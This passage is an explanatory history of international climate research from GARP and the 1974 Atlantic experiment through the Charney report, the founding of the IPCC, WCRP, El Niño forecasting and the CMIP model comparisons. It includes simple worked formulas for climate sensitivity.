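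WMO and ICSU put GARP under a Joint Organizing Committee of twelve scientists, chaired by Bolin, who later became the first chairman of the IPCC. According to Ogura (1968), *Report on the First Session of the GARP Organizing Committee*, the committee considered all proposals for GARP and made recommendations to WMO and ICSU, which had to approve them before putting them into effect. A small planning staff in Geneva, under the Argentine scientist Rolando García, coordinated the work.

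This suited the weather services because they would not have to provide stations, ships or money for anything WMO had not approved. It suited the scientists because the committee decided what to propose, and a government that wanted a different experiment had to argue for it on scientific grounds or reject the whole recommendation. Robert White, a meteorologist and senior American official, praised the committee's independence in *Science, Politics, and International Atmospheric and Oceanic Programs* (White, 1982) and called GARP "remarkably successful". But he warned that scientific and political conditions had changed too much for the new climate programme to simply copy it.

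The committee was small enough to work, but it hardly represented the world. Two members came from the United States, two from the Soviet Union and one each from Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and West Germany. According to the list that Ogura, the Japanese member, published at the time, the Americans were Smagorinsky and Verner Suomi, a satellite specialist. This contradicts Malone's interview, in which he recalled that he and Charney chose Smagorinsky and Frederick Shuman during a two-hour walk.

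### Bringing in the Soviet Union

Charney had started looking for Soviet partners before Kennedy's speech. He studied Russian for four months and spent six weeks in the Soviet Union in 1961, where he met dozens of researchers. In his diary, quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Article spotlight* (2026), he wrote that the climatologist Mikhail Budyko "held out little hope" for cooperation in the political climate of the time. Kirill Kondratiev was more optimistic.

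Weather satellites gave the American and Soviet governments a reason to cooperate. In March 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that a joint system would be a great service to mankind, and the WMO asked the research directors of the two countries' weather services to develop plans for the World Weather Watch. In the spring of 1964, Bolin, Kaplan and Malone went to Moscow for an ICSU meeting and discussed the research programme with Alexander Oboukhov. Oboukhov had just become president of the meteorology association, so his support was useful against its other officers as well as in Moscow. Bolin copied him on every major letter, and Oboukhov and Kondratiev joined the small planning committee.

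Malone also described a gathering of about a dozen people on a barge in Moscow. Charney explained the plan, and Andrei Monin, a leading figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, answered, "Hey, this is great, let's do it." The quotation may not be exact, but Monin did become one of the two Soviet members of the Joint Organizing Committee. The other, Victor Bugaev, was research director of the Soviet weather service, so both the academy and the government were represented.

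### The tropical Atlantic experiment, 1974

GARP's first large experiment studied tropical clouds. Tall cumulus clouds carry heat and moisture upwards over the warm oceans and affect winds far away. To parameterize them better, modellers needed simultaneous measurements of the clouds and the surrounding air.

The planners wanted to work around the Marshall Islands in the western Pacific, where storms are frequent and there is no monsoon to complicate the research. In March 1970 a conference in Brussels recommended the Atlantic instead, and its report cited only a probable lack of international support for the Pacific site. In *Relocation of GATE from the Pacific to the Atlantic*, Zhang, Wallace and colleagues (2022) found that the reason was a memorandum, preserved in Charney's papers, in which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ruled out the islands as a base for ships or aircraft. Without a nearby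 base, the costs and flying times would have been too great. The US military could therefore decide where the scientists worked, even though the scientists formally had joint control of the programme. Japan withdrew after the move and proposed an experiment in the East China Sea.

The GARP Atlantic Tropical Experiment (GATE) ran from June to September 1974, with 39 ships, 13 aircraft, six satellites and more than 1,000 land stations. Over 5,000 people from 72 countries took part. Two Soviet ships had rehearsed in the same ocean two years earlier, and their work with radar served as a model for the American and Canadian ships.

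The organisers arranged the instruments to observe four sizes of weather system at once. The widest network covered the tropical Atlantic and part of Africa to track waves in the wind. Off West Africa, a hexagon of ships surrounded an area large enough to contain a cluster of clouds, and a smaller hexagon inside it recorded groups of storms. Radars on four ships and aircraft from Dakar, in Senegal, observed individual storm cells. Researchers could measure the air entering and leaving a cluster and work out how the clouds inside had changed it. Zipser (2024), in *The GATE Aircraft Program*, recalls being asked to write the scientific plan for the aircraft only seven years after graduate school.

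The measurements showed that clusters of tropical storms produce rain from broad layers of cloud as well as from tall towers. Researchers also used them to distinguish fast-moving lines of storms from clusters that hardly move. Hundreds of scientific papers followed, and researchers still test detailed cloud models against the data. The main practical aim was to represent these clouds in global models, but a quarter of a century later there was still no satisfactory way to do so.

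### The global weather experiment, 1978 to 1979

Charney's global measurement took place from December 1978 to November 1979, about seventeen years after he proposed it. The most detailed account is the Executive Office of the President's *World Weather Program Plan for Fiscal Years 1980 and 1981* (1980). This budget document presented the experiment as a success before most of the analysis had begun, so it is more reliable on equipment than on results.

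Virtually all of WMO's 147 members contributed through their ordinary weather observations, and 67 countries provided something extra. During two special periods, in the first and middle parts of 1979, they added most of the instruments for the tropics:

| Added instruments | Number | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting buoys | Over 300, from eight countries | Air pressure and water temperature in the southern oceans |
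| Ships releasing weather balloons | About 50, not all at once | Winds over the tropical oceans |
| Instruments dropped from American aircraft | Over 4,000 successful soundings | Winds within 10° of the equator |
| Long-distance balloons | About 160 in each special period | Tropical winds at a height of about 14 km |
| Airliners with automatic recorders | About 80, with over 600,000 reports | Wind and temperature along their routes |
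| Satellites in fixed positions above the equator | Five | Cloud movements, from which analysts estimated winds |

The buoys were especially important for interpreting satellite data. A satellite can measure the temperature of successive layers of air, and analysts can use those temperatures to calculate each layer's thickness. To work out the pressure higher up, they also need the pressure at the surface, which the buoys reported from southern oceans that few ships crossed.

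The Soviet Union supplied 13 of the ships that measured tropical winds, more than twice as many as the United States. The People's Republic of China, which had withdrawn from the International Geophysical Year, sent two. But a Soviet satellite intended for the Indian Ocean was late, so the United States moved an old, partly broken satellite there. Because the United States was already running two such satellites, the most it could operate at once, the European Space Agency helped to operate this one from a station in Spain. Without this arrangement, the experiment would have lost the best view of the Indian monsoon.

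Twenty-two data centres did the initial processing. Smagorinsky's laboratory in Princeton and the new European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in England then combined the measurements into a consistent record of the atmosphere. The American plan estimated the data at more than 14 billion bits, or a little under two gigabytes, and projected that checking it would occupy Princeton's computer for most of a year.

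### What forecasters and climate scientists gained

Before the experiment, researchers could not easily tell whether a forecast had failed because of poor measurements or a poor model. Afterward, they could rerun a forecast with some of the data left out to see how much worse it became, or give the same data to different models. *Bibliography of GARP Papers, 1979–1982* (LeMone, 2025) lists studies of both kinds, including a comparison of forecasts from several global models. Gates and Newson conclude that the experiment proved the need for a better permanent observing system.

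Forecasts began to reach further ahead. ECMWF started issuing regular forecasts in August 1979, during the experiment. It calculated ten days ahead but sent only the first seven to its member countries, according to Lopez and Rodwell in *Forty years of medium-range forecasting*. This progress was not all due to GARP. European governments had founded the centre under a separate agreement in 1975, and its work also depended on faster computers and better models. Still, its forecasts came close to the range that Charney had cited when arguing for the programme.

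The benefits for climate research were less direct. Modellers gained a far more complete picture of the winds and temperatures they were trying to simulate. But one year of data was too little to show how the climate varies, and 1979 was not typical. Van Loon and Mo (1985), in *The zonal harmonic and the yearly and half-yearly waves on the Southern Hemisphere*, found that a normally small yearly cycle in air pressure was large in the Antarctic that year.

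A meeting that GARP held in Sweden in the summer of 1974 was probably more important for climate science than either experiment. Bolin chaired it, and WMO and ICSU published its report as *The physical basis of climate and climate modelling* (1975). According to Gates and Newson, this report was the first to set out the need to include oceans, ice, land and living matter in global climate models. The report also called for model experiments on how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and recommended a separate international programme on climate, which WMO and ICSU started in 1980.

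## Carbon dioxide becomes the shared problem, 1970 to 1988

When the 1974 GARP meeting in Sweden called for model experiments on carbon dioxide, very few people were available to run them. The American Institute of Physics counted only about 75 papers published worldwide on any aspect of climate change in 1975. The subject had no committed sponsor in any government. Hubert Lamb's Climatic Research Unit in England, one of the few institutions devoted to it, survived on grants from private foundations. Yet in September 1988 Margaret Thatcher told the Royal Society that global warming was a key issue. Better models and measurements contributed to this change, as did a series of meetings and reports in which scientists worked out what they could jointly tell governments.

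### Warming or cooling?

In 1970 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hosted a month-long study of environmental problems, including climate. All but one of the participants lived in the United States, and some felt that global problems needed a more international group. The next year, experts from 14 countries met in Stockholm for the Study of Man's Impact on Climate, which governments and private donors funded.

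In the early 1970s, scientists could not agree on whether people were warming or cooling the planet. Burning coal and oil releases carbon dioxide but also produces a haze of fine particles that reflects sunlight. The northern hemisphere had cooled slightly since the 1940s. In July 1971 two NASA scientists, Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, published a calculation in which quadrupling the haze cooled the Earth by as much as 3.5 °C, while doubling carbon dioxide warmed it by only 0.8 °C.

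Within a few years Schneider had concluded that he and Rasool had greatly underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide and overestimated the effect of haze. Carbon dioxide also accumulates in the air, whereas rain washes haze out of the lower atmosphere within a week or two. If emissions of both hold steady, the cooling stays the same while the warming keeps growing. Some newspapers and magazines of the 1970s ran stories about a coming ice age, but cooling was never the majority view in research journals. In 2008 Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck surveyed papers from 1965 to 1979 and found 7 that pointed to cooling and 44 that pointed to warming.

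The Stockholm group agreed that human activity might shift the climate dangerously "in the next hundred years", partly because melting polar ice would speed up any warming. It asked for a large international monitoring programme, and its report was required reading for delegates to the 1972 United Nations environment conference, which led to the creation of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Severe droughts then made governments worry about food supplies, and in 1974 the General Assembly asked WMO to study climate change.

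### Coal brings a new patron

After the 1973 oil embargo, American officials looked to coal, which was abundant in the United States and releases more carbon dioxide than oil or gas for the same energy. This gave energy agencies their own reason to study carbon dioxide. In 1977 the Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, held a workshop as an early step in a thorough study of the problem. That year a National Academies panel led by Roger Revelle concluded in *Energy and Climate* that climate might be the main limit on fossil fuel use over the next few centuries. The panel thought its results should lead "neither to panic nor to complacency", and called for research.

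Robert White chaired the first World Climate Conference in Geneva in February 1979. The organisers had commissioned review papers well in advance and circulated them for criticism, a procedure that many later meetings copied. More than 300 experts from over 50 countries discussed the papers at the conference. They could agree only on "serious concern" that human activity might cause significant changes in climate, and on the need to prepare. The statement attracted little notice, but in the same year WMO and ICSU set up the World Climate Programme, which the conference's planners had proposed.

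The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald challenged energy policy more directly. He had led a climate study by JASON, a group of scientists who usually advised on defence. The study estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2 to 3 °C. In 1979 President Carter proposed spending $88 billion to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. MacDonald argued in the *Washington Post* that such subsidies were a mistake, because these fuels would release more carbon dioxide than the existing mix of fuels. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had recently heard about the problem from the West German chancellor, asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance. The president's science office also wanted an independent review, and White contacted Jule Charney directly.

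### Five days at Woods Hole

Charney's group of nine met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July 1979. It included Bert Bolin, Akio Arakawa, Cecil Leith and several oceanographers. The group asked only how well anyone could predict the climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule, and left out economics, future emissions and effects on society. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), runs to 22 pages.

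They relied mainly on five GCM experiments, by Syukuro Manabe's team in Princeton and James Hansen's in New York. None of the nine belonged to either team, and only one of the experiments had appeared in print:

| Experiment | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide | Seasons | Clouds | How the group knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | About 3 °C | No | Fixed | Published paper |
| Manabe 2 | About 3 °C | No | Free to change | Manuscript |
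| Manabe 3 | About 2 °C | Yes | Fixed | Personal communication |
| Hansen 1 | 3.5 °C | Yes | Free to change | Research proposal |
| Hansen 2 | 3.9 °C | No | Free to change | Personal communication |

The group also had results from the British Meteorological Office but set them aside because that model held sea surface temperature fixed, which prevented much of the warming it was supposed to estimate.

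Charney and his colleagues then looked for why the two teams' results differed. Hansen's formula for tall clouds carried moisture too high because it ignored how cloud mixes with the drier air around it, while Manabe's probably did not carry moisture high enough. Snow and ice reached too far towards the equator in Hansen's first experiment and not far enough in Manabe's first two. Both kinds of error would exaggerate the warming in Hansen's model and reduce it in Manabe's. The group therefore took 2 °C from Manabe's third experiment as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's experiments as an upper bound. It allowed another 0.5 °C for error at the bottom and 1 °C at the top, where high clouds made the result less certain. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C, though the group called its bounds "at best informed guesses".

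Charney's group also warned that water between the ocean's surface layer and the deep sea could absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so that people might notice it only after a much larger change had become inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's Climate Research Board, wrote in the foreword that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late".

That October, Suomi's board complained about the "hurried and irregular procedures" behind the study (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010, *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*). Readers had taken the study for the board's official position, despite a disclaimer. A few capable people, given one narrow question, had produced an answer in a week, but the process had bypassed the colleagues who would have to defend that answer.

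### Feedbacks, and why the range stayed wide

The calculation behind climate sensitivity starts with the forcing, the extra heating that a change imposes before the temperature has responded. Charney's group put the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at about 4 watts per square metre, and later calculations brought it down to about 3.7. A warmer planet also radiates more heat to space, about 3.2 watts per square metre for each degree. Without any other changes, the planet would regain its balance after warming by

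3.7 / 3.2 ≈ 1.2 °C

Other things do change, because warmer air holds more water vapour and snow melts. If f is the share of the final warming that such feedbacks supply, then ΔT = 1.2 + f ΔT, and so

ΔT = 1.2 / (1 − f)

The warming is 2.4 °C when f is 0.5, 3.0 °C when f is 0.6, and 4.0 °C when f is 0.7. Each equal increase in f adds more warming than the last, so an error of 0.1 in f matters far more when the feedbacks are strong. The formula applies only while f is below 1.

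Clouds are the main reason f is hard to estimate precisely. Charney and colleagues estimated that 1 percent more cloud at every level would reduce the sunlight the Earth absorbs by 0.9 watts per square metre and the infrared it loses by 0.5. The net cooling of 0.4 watts would cancel a tenth of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. In 1979 nobody had cloud observations good enough to check a model this closely, and modellers still have to parameterize most clouds.

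The warming that had already happened was less help than one might expect. In principle, one can calculate

S = 3.7 × ΔT / (F − N)

where ΔT is the warming so far, F is the total forcing so far and N is the heat still going into the ocean. Suppose the world has warmed by 0.8 °C and the ocean is taking up 0.6 watts per square metre. If F is 2.2 watts, the sensitivity is about 1.9 °C. If haze has cancelled more of the greenhouse effect and F is only 1.4 watts, the sensitivity is 3.7 °C. For decades, uncertainty about haze was large enough to allow both answers.

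So the range hardly moved until 2021. The IPCC gave 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1990, raised the bottom to 2 °C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013. Its current range, from 2021, is 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C and at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. The assessors narrowed the range by combining evidence from cloud observations, the warming since the 19th century and the climates of the distant past, which have largely separate sources of error. In the formula, Charney's range corresponds to f between 0.2 and 0.73, and the 2021 range to f between 0.52 and 0.7. Forty years of work greatly reduced the uncertainty about the feedbacks, but mostly at the low end, where a change in f has the least effect on the temperature.

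### The academy advises waiting, 1983

In 1980 Congress passed Carter's synthetic fuels programme and, partly to satisfy Ribicoff, ordered the academy to carry out a comprehensive study of carbon dioxide. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee. Its members included Revelle, Joseph Smagorinsky and the economists Thomas Schelling and William Nordhaus. After almost a year's delay over funding, the committee published *Changing Climate*, a report of nearly 500 pages, in October 1983.

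The committee did not dispute Charney's physics. In the chapter *Effects of Carbon Dioxide*, Smagorinsky reprinted excerpts from Charney's report and from a second review, which he had led in 1982. But other chapters made the problem look less urgent. Nordhaus and Gary Yohe expected carbon dioxide to double around 2070, compared with about 2035 if fuel use kept growing at its old rate. They also attached probabilities to their projections. The emissions chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' *Changing Climate* defends this by arguing that listing possible futures without their likelihoods leads to "endless arguments" about which to take seriously. Revelle predicted that the sea would rise by about 70 cm in a century, at most half of earlier estimates.

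Another panel thought the temperature record favoured the lower part of the 1.5 to 4.5 °C range. Its argument depended on the pre-industrial carbon dioxide level. By the logarithmic rule, a rise from 300 to 340 parts per million is 18 percent of a doubling, while a rise from 265 to 340 is 36 percent. The same observed warming therefore implies half the sensitivity if the starting level was 265 rather than 300, as one committee member thought possible. Ice cores have since put the level at about 280. The panel acknowledged that its argument would fail if something else, such as haze, had also influenced the temperature.

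The committee expressed deep concern and asked for more research, including on alternative fuels, but it advised against changing energy policy yet. A smaller academy panel led by Schelling had written in 1980, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." Suomi had concluded the opposite, that waiting for more evidence could mean acting too late, because the ocean delays warming.

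In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that Nierenberg had rewritten the report's conclusions to play down the physical scientists' worries. In their view, a consensus for limiting carbon dioxide was emerging by 1980, and he sided with the economists against it, partly for political reasons. The reply by Nierenberg and colleagues draws on committee minutes and letters. It is not a disinterested source, since Nicolas Nierenberg and Victoria Tschinkel are William Nierenberg's children, but several of its points are hard to dismiss:

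- Congress had asked for an assessment of economic and social effects, so the economists were there for a reason.
- The Climate Research Board chose Nierenberg to lead its carbon dioxide work a year before Ronald Reagan's election.
- Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, wrote most of the 90-page synthesis, and no committee member recorded a major dissent from it.
- Only two outside reviewers objected strongly to its balance, one because it was too calm and the other because it was not calm enough.

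The documents make it unlikely that Nierenberg imposed the conclusions on unwilling colleagues. They also suggest that the consensus of 1980 covered warming but not yet policy. The Environmental Protection Agency published much more alarming forecasts the same week, and it too found no practical way to prevent most of the warming. Even so, the committee's unanimity does not show that its advice to wait followed from the science, because that advice rested on judgments about adaptation, future technology and the cost of acting early. The Reagan administration used the report to dismiss the agency's forecasts.

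### Villach and its seven advisers

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian biologist who headed UNEP, wanted an international assessment. From 1980, UNEP, WMO and ICSU sponsored a series of meetings in Villach, Austria. At the first meeting, the scientists thought it was too early to plan for controlling carbon dioxide. When experts from 29 countries met there in October 1985, they had new evidence from ice cores that the air had held much less carbon dioxide during ice ages. The early 1980s had also brought the warmest years since good records began in the 19th century.

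The most surprising new result was that other gases together seemed to be adding about as much warming as carbon dioxide. Methane, nitrous oxide and the chlorofluorocarbons used in refrigerators and spray cans are far scarcer than carbon dioxide, but each added molecule absorbs much more infrared. The equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide could therefore arrive in about half the time, perhaps by the 2030s. Bolin recalled that the issue "suddenly" became much more urgent.

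The scientists at Villach attended as individuals, so they did not need their governments' permission to speak. They concluded that the first half of the twenty-first century could bring a larger rise in temperature than any in human history. They also pointed out that governments were building dams and managing farmland on the assumption that the climate would not change, and suggested considering a global treaty. The organisers had included such policy questions in the programme by commissioning a keynote on decisions under uncertainty, William Clark's *On the Practical Implications of the Carbon Dioxide Question* (1985).

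In 1986 the three sponsors set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases to follow up. It had seven members, little money and no official connection to governments. It depended heavily on private foundations and on people who already favoured restricting emissions. Participants at a workshop it organised in Bellagio, Italy, in 1987 proposed limiting global warming to 0.1 °C a decade, and some of them began planning a larger conference in Toronto.

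### The summer of 1988

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and heatwave in the United States, Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent certain the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. He also said that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. In *Climate Change Skepticism and Denial*, the sociologist Dunlap (2013) credits this testimony with helping to turn a little-known issue into a widely recognised social problem. Many climate scientists accepted that the world was warming but thought Hansen had gone too far in attributing it to the greenhouse effect. Five years earlier, Nierenberg's committee had found no confirmed sign of carbon dioxide's effect in the temperature record.

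The Toronto conference opened four days later with about 300 people, most of them invited experts. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments had agreed to cut chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Toronto organisers hoped for a similar agreement on greenhouse gases. The conference called for the world to cut its emissions to 20 percent below the 1988 level by 2005, but by then they had risen by more than a third.

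Scientists whom governments had not appointed were now demanding very expensive policies. The US State Department and Environmental Protection Agency wanted a climate treaty and needed scientific advice that other countries would accept. The advisory group's seven experts could not speak credibly for dozens of disciplines, and its links with environmentalists made its advice easy to dismiss as partisan. Conservatives in the Reagan administration feared that these independent scientists would keep making strong public statements. They also distrusted WMO and other United Nations bodies.

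A panel of government representatives suited both sides of the treaty debate. Supporters would get findings that governments could not easily disown, and opponents would have a say in the wording. WMO and UNEP created the IPCC in 1988, and it first met that November. Within two years the advisory group had stopped meeting.

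## The World Climate Research Programme and the comparison of models

The IPCC does no research of its own, so from the start its reports depended on work that others planned and paid for. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which WMO and ICSU started in 1980 as the successor to GARP, did much of the planning. WCRP has never had much money. Its committees work out what scientists should study together, and national agencies decide which parts to fund.

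### Sponsors, scientists and a small office

WCRP kept most of GARP's organizational structure. A Joint Scientific Committee chooses the priorities, and a small staff in Geneva supports it. Joseph Smagorinsky chaired the committee's first meeting, in Amsterdam in 1980. Gates and Newson recall in the Boletín de la OMM, WMO's bulletin, that a full scientific plan took another four years to produce. The plan's two main aims were to find out how predictable the climate is and how much people influence it. Oceanographers at first worked with WCRP through their own committee. In 1993 the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, part of UNESCO, became WCRP's third sponsor.

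WCRP's central budget is tiny. In May 2025, its *Financial Landscape And Opportunities* forecast that the programme would receive 950,000 Swiss francs in 2026 if every contributor paid. The United States would provide 457,000, WMO 320,000, other countries 150,000 and the oceanographic commission 23,000. The money goes mostly on meetings, training and office costs, while national budgets pay for ships, satellites, supercomputers and nearly all salaries.

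Nobody can order an agency to take part, so a project does best when agencies already want its results. El Niño was an ideal subject because it can ruin fisheries and harvests on several continents at once.

### Ten years on the tropical ocean

In most years, the trade winds push warm surface water west across the Pacific, and cold water rises off South America. Air sinks over the cold water and rises over the warm, which strengthens the winds. During an El Niño, the winds weaken, warm water spreads back east, the temperature difference shrinks, and the winds weaken further. The meteorologist Jacob Bjerknes worked out this loop in the 1960s. Because the ocean changes much more slowly than the air, the loop suggested that forecasters might predict average conditions months ahead, though not the weather on a given day.

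Early attempts to predict El Niño failed. In 1975 the oceanographer Klaus Wyrtki proposed that when the trade winds drop, a wave in the upper ocean carries the change eastward across the Pacific in about 50 days. He and his colleagues used this idea to make the first El Niño forecast, and ships went to observe the event off Ecuador and Peru, but no El Niño came. Then a huge one in 1982 surprised the experts. Particles from a volcanic eruption in Mexico had filled the stratosphere and spoiled satellite measurements of the sea's temperature, and the warming did not begin off South America as earlier ones had. Planners had intended to send out ships once an El Niño started, but now decided to measure the ocean continuously.

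The Tropical Ocean and Global Atmosphere programme (TOGA) ran under WCRP from 1985 to 1994. The National Research Council's *Learning to Predict Climate Variations Associated with El Nino* (1996) is the fullest review of it, although the panel behind the review had advised the programme for ten years. The review attributes much of TOGA's success to a division of labour between a group of scientists who gave advice, a project office that carried out the plan, and a board of governments that looked for equipment and money. The board began with 14 countries and ended with 18, including Peru, Indonesia and India. According to the National Research Council, officials from different US agencies sat in on one another's funding panels, and one agency sometimes paid for a proposal that a scientist had sent to another.

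TOGA's main instrument was a line of buoys moored across the equatorial Pacific. Stanley Hayes, of a government laboratory in Seattle, developed a buoy that measured wind and upper-ocean temperature and transmitted the readings immediately. Building the network took the whole decade. According to the TAO project's *History of the array*, crews from six countries deployed more than 400 buoys on 83 cruises and finished the array of nearly 70 moorings in TOGA's last month.

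Useful forecasts came sooner. In 1986 Mark Cane, Stephen Zebiak and Sean Dolan, at Columbia University, correctly predicted an El Niño with a simplified model of the tropical Pacific. By the end of the programme, some models could predict the temperature of the tropical Pacific months to a year ahead, and Peru, Brazil and Australia were using the forecasts. But the National Research Council also found that TOGA had neglected the other oceans, that forecasts for the United States still had little skill, and that the array was finished too late for its value to be demonstrated. Christopher Landsea and John Knaff found in 2000 that a simple statistical method had predicted the very strong El Niño of 1997 at least as well as the elaborate models had.

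### Who kept the buoys running

When TOGA ended, its buoys still needed a ship to visit them every year. The Seattle laboratory maintained them until the mid-2000s, when the National Data Buoy Center, part of the US weather service, took over. In 2012 budget cuts led NOAA, which runs both, to retire the ship that serviced them. Business Standard reported that by January 2014 scientists were receiving data from only 40 percent of the array. By March the figure was 28 percent. Maintenance cost about $10 million a year, less than 1 percent of NOAA's budget, according to Insurance Journal's *National Weather Service Warns Accuracy of Forecasts in Danger Over Damaged Buoys* (2014).

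In response to the alarm, NOAA sent out more cruises, and *The Revitalized Tropical Atmosphere-Ocean Array (TAO)* reported that more than half the data had returned by the end of July. NOAA and its Japanese partner also asked for a review of the whole system. The resulting renewal began in 2022, according to the National Data Buoy Center's *TAO Program Information*, and should continue through 2027. When another strong El Niño developed in 2026, NOAA again relied on the network to track it, according to Saildrone (2026), a company that supplies drones for the same purpose.

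As with Keeling's carbon dioxide record, research agencies had a reason to start the measurements but not to maintain them indefinitely. Moving the measurements to a weather service solved part of the problem, since forecasters need the data every day, but a budget cut at one agency could still stop most of them within two years.

### From Livermore to a worldwide comparison

WCRP's other great success, model intercomparison, needed even less central money. By the late 1980s, more than a dozen groups had GCMs, and their answers differed. Each group chose its own inputs, so it was hard to tell whether the models or the experiments caused the differences. In a model intercomparison, many groups run the same experiment on their own models and publish the results in one format.

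In 1989, Robert Cess, an American atmospheric scientist, and his colleagues had 14 groups run the same experiment. Each group raised and lowered the sea surface temperature in its model by 2 °C and recorded how much the radiation leaving the planet changed. The models' sensitivities varied about threefold. When Cess's team counted only the radiation from cloudless skies, most of the disagreement vanished, suggesting that clouds were the main cause. Charney's panel had suspected clouds ten years earlier, but it had results from only two teams, which had set up their experiments differently.

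That same year, the US Department of Energy created a programme under Lawrence Gates to compare climate models at Livermore, which had let Cecil Leith's pioneering model lapse. The programme's first large exercise was the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which a WCRP working group sponsored. Each modelling group simulated the years 1979 to 1988 with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, carbon dioxide level and solar brightness. Because the ocean conditions were fixed, any errors had to come mainly from how the models simulated the atmosphere and land.

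By 1995, 31 groups had contributed, almost all of those in the world that had such a model. Gates and his colleagues reported in 1999 that the average of all the models was reasonably close to the observed pressure, temperature and winds. The models simulated cloud cover poorly, especially in the southern hemisphere. No model was best at everything, which made it hard for any group to claim that the others should adopt its code.

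AMIP could not test how the air and the sea change together. WCRP therefore started the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) in 1995, for models that simulate both. At first the groups simulated only an unchanging climate. Even this was difficult, because many models drifted away from realistic temperatures unless their builders added artificial flows of heat and water between air and sea. Comparison made these corrections visible, and by the mid-2000s most groups no longer used them.

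| Phase | Participants | Main addition | Archive, in gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second, from 1995 | About 20 models | An unchanging climate, then carbon dioxide rising by 1 percent a year | Under 1,000 |
| Third, mid-2000s | 17 groups, 24 models | The 20th century and possible futures | About 32,000 by 2007 |
| Fifth, early 2010s | Over 20 groups, over 50 models | The carbon cycle and ten-year predictions | About 2 million |
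| Sixth, from about 2016 | 49 groups, about 100 models | A permanent core of standard runs | Over 10 million |
| Seventh, from 2026 | Over 30 centres expected | A fast track for the IPCC | Over 5 million expected |

The organisers skipped the number four so that the numbers of later phases would match those of the IPCC's reports. The archive totals are only a rough guide, because some counts include duplicate copies and the last is a forecast.

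### The entry ticket

To join the sixth phase, a group had to complete a few standard runs: a long simulation of the preindustrial climate, a repeat of AMIP, a simulation of the years since 1850, and two experiments with rising carbon dioxide. In one, the gas increases by 1 percent a year, which doubles it in 70 years, and in the other it quadruples at once. Everything else was optional, and specialists in subjects such as clouds or ice sheets designed their own sets of experiments. Researchers could compare new models with old ones because the small compulsory core hardly changed.

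The sudden quadrupling is unrealistic, but it is useful for estimating climate sensitivity without waiting thousands of simulated years for the ocean to settle. As the model warms, the imbalance between the heat it gains and the heat it loses shrinks roughly along a straight line:

N = F − λΔT

Here F is the initial forcing, ΔT is the warming so far, N is the remaining imbalance, and λ is the extra heat lost for each degree of warming. Suppose F is 7.4 watts per square metre, and N has fallen to 2.4 after 4 °C of warming. Then λ is 1.25, and the imbalance will reach zero at 7.4 / 1.25, or about 5.9 °C. A quadrupling is two doublings, and by Arrhenius's logarithmic rule each doubling adds the same forcing, so the sensitivity is about 3 °C. In practice the line bends somewhat, because the pattern of warming changes over time.

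Common file formats were as important as common experiments. Groups must convert their results to netCDF, a format developed at UCAR, and use the same names and units. Near-surface air temperature, for example, is always "tas" and in kelvins. A student can run one program on every model's output without learning how any of the models works. In the third phase, Livermore collected the files, partly from disks that groups sent by post. The archive later became too large for one laboratory, and an international network of data centres, the Earth System Grid Federation, now stores it.

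Open access let more people do climate research. By March 2007, more than 1,000 people had registered to use the third phase's data, and they had published over 200 papers. Few of them could have built or run a GCM. Open access also exposed each model to criticism from people its builders had never met.

### The models that warmed too fast

In the sixth phase, several models gave surprisingly high sensitivities. Mark Zelinka of Livermore and his colleagues examined 27 models in 2020 and found values from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, with ten above 4.5 °C, the top of Charney's range. They traced the higher sensitivities mainly to low clouds outside the tropics.

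Part of the reason was that newer models simulated clouds over the Southern Ocean more realistically. Older models had put too much ice in these clouds. As the air warmed, the ice turned to droplets, which reflect more sunlight, and this held back the warming. Newer models started with more realistic amounts of liquid and had less ice to melt, so this effect was weaker. Correcting the error had probably exposed other errors that it had hidden.

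Other evidence also counted against the hottest models. Many of them simulated too much warming since about 1980, a period when changes in haze hid less of the greenhouse effect than before. NCAR's model, which had a sensitivity above 5 °C, simulated a last ice age about 11 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate, almost twice the cooling that sediments and other records indicate.

Earlier IPCC reports had taken their ranges of future temperature largely from the spread of the models. The 2021 report compared each model's recent warming with observations and gave less weight to models that did not match. It combined the result with a much simpler model, adjusted to the report's own estimate of climate sensitivity, which was based on several kinds of evidence. For regional changes such as rainfall, the report often used what the models showed at 2 °C of warming, regardless of the year they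 reached it, because a model that warms too fast may still show a realistic regional pattern at that temperature.

In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and four other climate scientists warned in *Nature* that many studies using the archive were still averaging all the models equally, and so exaggerating the warming. They suggested leaving out models that warmed by less than 1.4 °C or more than 2.2 °C by the time carbon dioxide doubled in the 1 percent run. This filter is sensible for a best estimate of global temperature but less suitable for worst-case planning. A model that fails it may still simulate storms or monsoons better than one that passes.

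### What an average can hide

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If the typical error of one model is σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average of n models is

σ √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

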